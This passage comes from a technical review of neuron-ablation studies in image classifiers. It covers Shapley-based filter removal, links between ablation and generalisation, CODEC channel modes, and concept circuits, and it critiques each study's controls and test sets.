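Ghorbani and Zou permanently removed filters from a SqueezeNet that classifies faces as male or female. Before this, it classified only 54.7% of Black women correctly in a test collection balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on this collection raised that figure to 81.9%. The average over all four groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the original type of data fell only slightly. These results are much better evidence of a repair because they include the people the change might have harmed. However, Ghorbani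 and Zou describe no separate test set for these faces, so some of the gain may come from choosing the filters and measuring the result on the same pictures.

A repair may also work only against the problem used to find it. Ghorbani and Zou removed 16 Inception-v3 filters that an attacker was exploiting with tiny changes to the pictures. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 74% to 67%. But they acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing could design a new attack that works.

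### Two meanings of "generalise"

Many earlier ablation experiments had a purpose other than testing whether single neurons are good explanations. Morcos and colleagues, for example, wanted to know why some networks generalise, meaning they work well on new pictures, while others only memorise their training pictures. They produced networks that memorise by shuffling the labels of some training pictures. When they set more and more neurons to zero in random order, the memorising networks lost accuracy faster than the others.

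A separate experiment tested whether networks are also sensitive to changes spread over many neurons. It added random noise to all the neurons at once, scaled to each neuron's normal variation, and the memorising networks were again more fragile. Across 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, resistance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures.

These results are about whether the network generalises, which is a separate question from whether an explanation of it generalises. One could explain a memorising network perfectly well by showing which neurons store which training pictures, or give a completely wrong explanation of a network that generalises.

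The best networks depend least on randomly chosen neurons, but this doesn't mean that single-neuron explanations are worst for them, because they may still depend heavily on a few particular neurons. Removing 20 random filters from Inception-v3 did not reduce its accuracy, while removing the 20 that Ghorbani and Zou selected eliminated almost all of it.

The finding that class-selective neurons tend to matter less for accuracy has similar limits. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that most of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came from the early layers. In later layers, the two were unrelated. Neither result is evidence against choosing neurons by intervention.

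*Selectivity considered harmful* points out that ablating a neuron also can't show whether the network needed to learn it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains that this is because the network was trained with the neuron present. If removing a stripe detector makes a network fail on zebras, that network relies on the detector, but another network trained without one might recognise zebras just as well.

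### Groups of channels

If neurons work together, a group may be a better unit of explanation than a single neuron. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for such groups with a method called CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, they use integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributes to the highest logit. They then use a sparse autoencoder to look for channels that tend to contribute together. Each pattern it finds is a "mode", a list of channels with weights, and each picture has a score for how strongly the mode is active in it.

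The modes followed the ImageNet classes more closely than single channels did, although the autoencoder never received the class labels. Contributions also gave better results than activations, but this comparison is less fair because contributions are measured towards the logit of the class the network chose, so they already contain information about the class. Single channels and modes share this advantage, so comparing them is more informative.

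To test the modes, Melander and colleagues took the two most closely related to the class "black widow" and removed 2% of the channels. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while the other classes were largely unaffected. Blocks in ResNet-50 output between 256 and 2,048 channels, so 2% of one block is between 5 and 41 channels. When they instead kept only those channels, the network could still recognise black widows but little else. They repeated such tests across all 1,000 classes, each time using a random other class as a control. The ablations became much more effective from the seventh block onwards.

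The masking test of Ahmad and colleagues needs this control to show that the neurons are specific to a class. CODEC was also stable, as retraining the autoencoder with other random seeds gave nearly identical modes. However, Melander and colleagues tested the channels on samples from the same 50,000 pictures they had used to find the modes, so the ablation results may be somewhat worse on new pictures. CODEC was also less effective in a vision transformer.

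The CODEC ablations also don't show that groups work better than a good list of single channels. They compare the selected channels with channels from activation-based groups, but not with the same number of channels ranked individually by their contribution to the class. If the individual ranking suppressed the black widow class just as well, the groups might still help people understand the network, but they wouldn't be needed to control it. CODEC also starts from each channel's net contribution, so it can miss paths that cancel each other out.

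In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) connect neurons that seem to represent the same concept. They start with a single picture and the neurons that respond to it unusually strongly. They switch off one of these neurons and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They connect the two neurons if the fall is large and many of the same pictures activate both most strongly. Repeating this through the layers produces a small circuit for each starting neuron. For a picture of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including one for flags and one for the sky.

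CODEC finds groups of neurons that serve the same output across thousands of pictures, while this method finds neurons that pass on similar information about one picture. It is therefore better at finding concepts that several classes share. For example, one circuit responded to a radiating pattern in both daisies and peacocks.

Kwon and colleagues did include a control with random neurons. They removed all the neurons in a picture's circuits, the same number of random neurons, or the same number of neurons from outside the circuits. The table shows the average fall in the logit over 100 pictures:

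| Network | Intact logit | Without circuit neurons | Without random neurons | Without neurons outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | −10.76 | −1.51 | −1.05 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | −11.28 | −3.66 | −2.88 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | −8.01 | −1.91 | −1.01 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | −4.39 | −2.33 | −1.46 |

The circuits clearly matter more than random neurons, though the difference is modest in MobileNetV3. But every circuit starts from neurons that are very active on the picture, while many of the random neurons may be almost inactive on it. Removing an inactive neuron has no effect, so equally active neurons from outside the circuits would be a fairer control. The test also uses the same picture that the circuits came from, so it doesn't show whether they predict anything about other pictures.

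The connections have the same problem with redundancy as Ahmad and colleagues' graphs. If a neuron in the next layer computes max(a, b), switching off a or b alone doesn't change its output, so the method connects it to neither. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that switching off one neuron at a time is only an approximation. They chose it because testing every combination would take too long.

### Why single neurons are still useful

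Some small sets of neurons have strong and specific effects. Forty of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 were enough to make it much worse at recognising zebras without lowering its overall accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 network that Chouman and colleagues studied, zeroing the 8 filters chosen for a class did about ten times as much damage to that class as zeroing 8 random ones. These results show that a short list of neurons can be informative, but not that any one neuron explains a class, because they measure the effects of sets.

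Looking at one neuron can also suggest how the classifier might fail. Two of the filters that matter most for "dumbbell" in Inception-v3 respond to the shape of a dumbbell and to people with visible arms, respectively, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include an arm. If the network relies on arms, it should be worse at recognising dumbbells lying on an empty floor than dumbbells held by a person, and switching off the arm filter should shrink that difference. Anyone could check this with a few dozen new photographs.

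Single neurons are also easy to find and change. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up channel 147 in a particular layer and set it to zero, whereas finding a CODEC mode also requires an autoencoder, and the mode's contents can depend on choices such as the number of modes. There may not be one correct group of neurons, since Yavuz found that separate sets of neurons in a language model could each change the same answer. Melander and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues also test groups by switching off individual channels.
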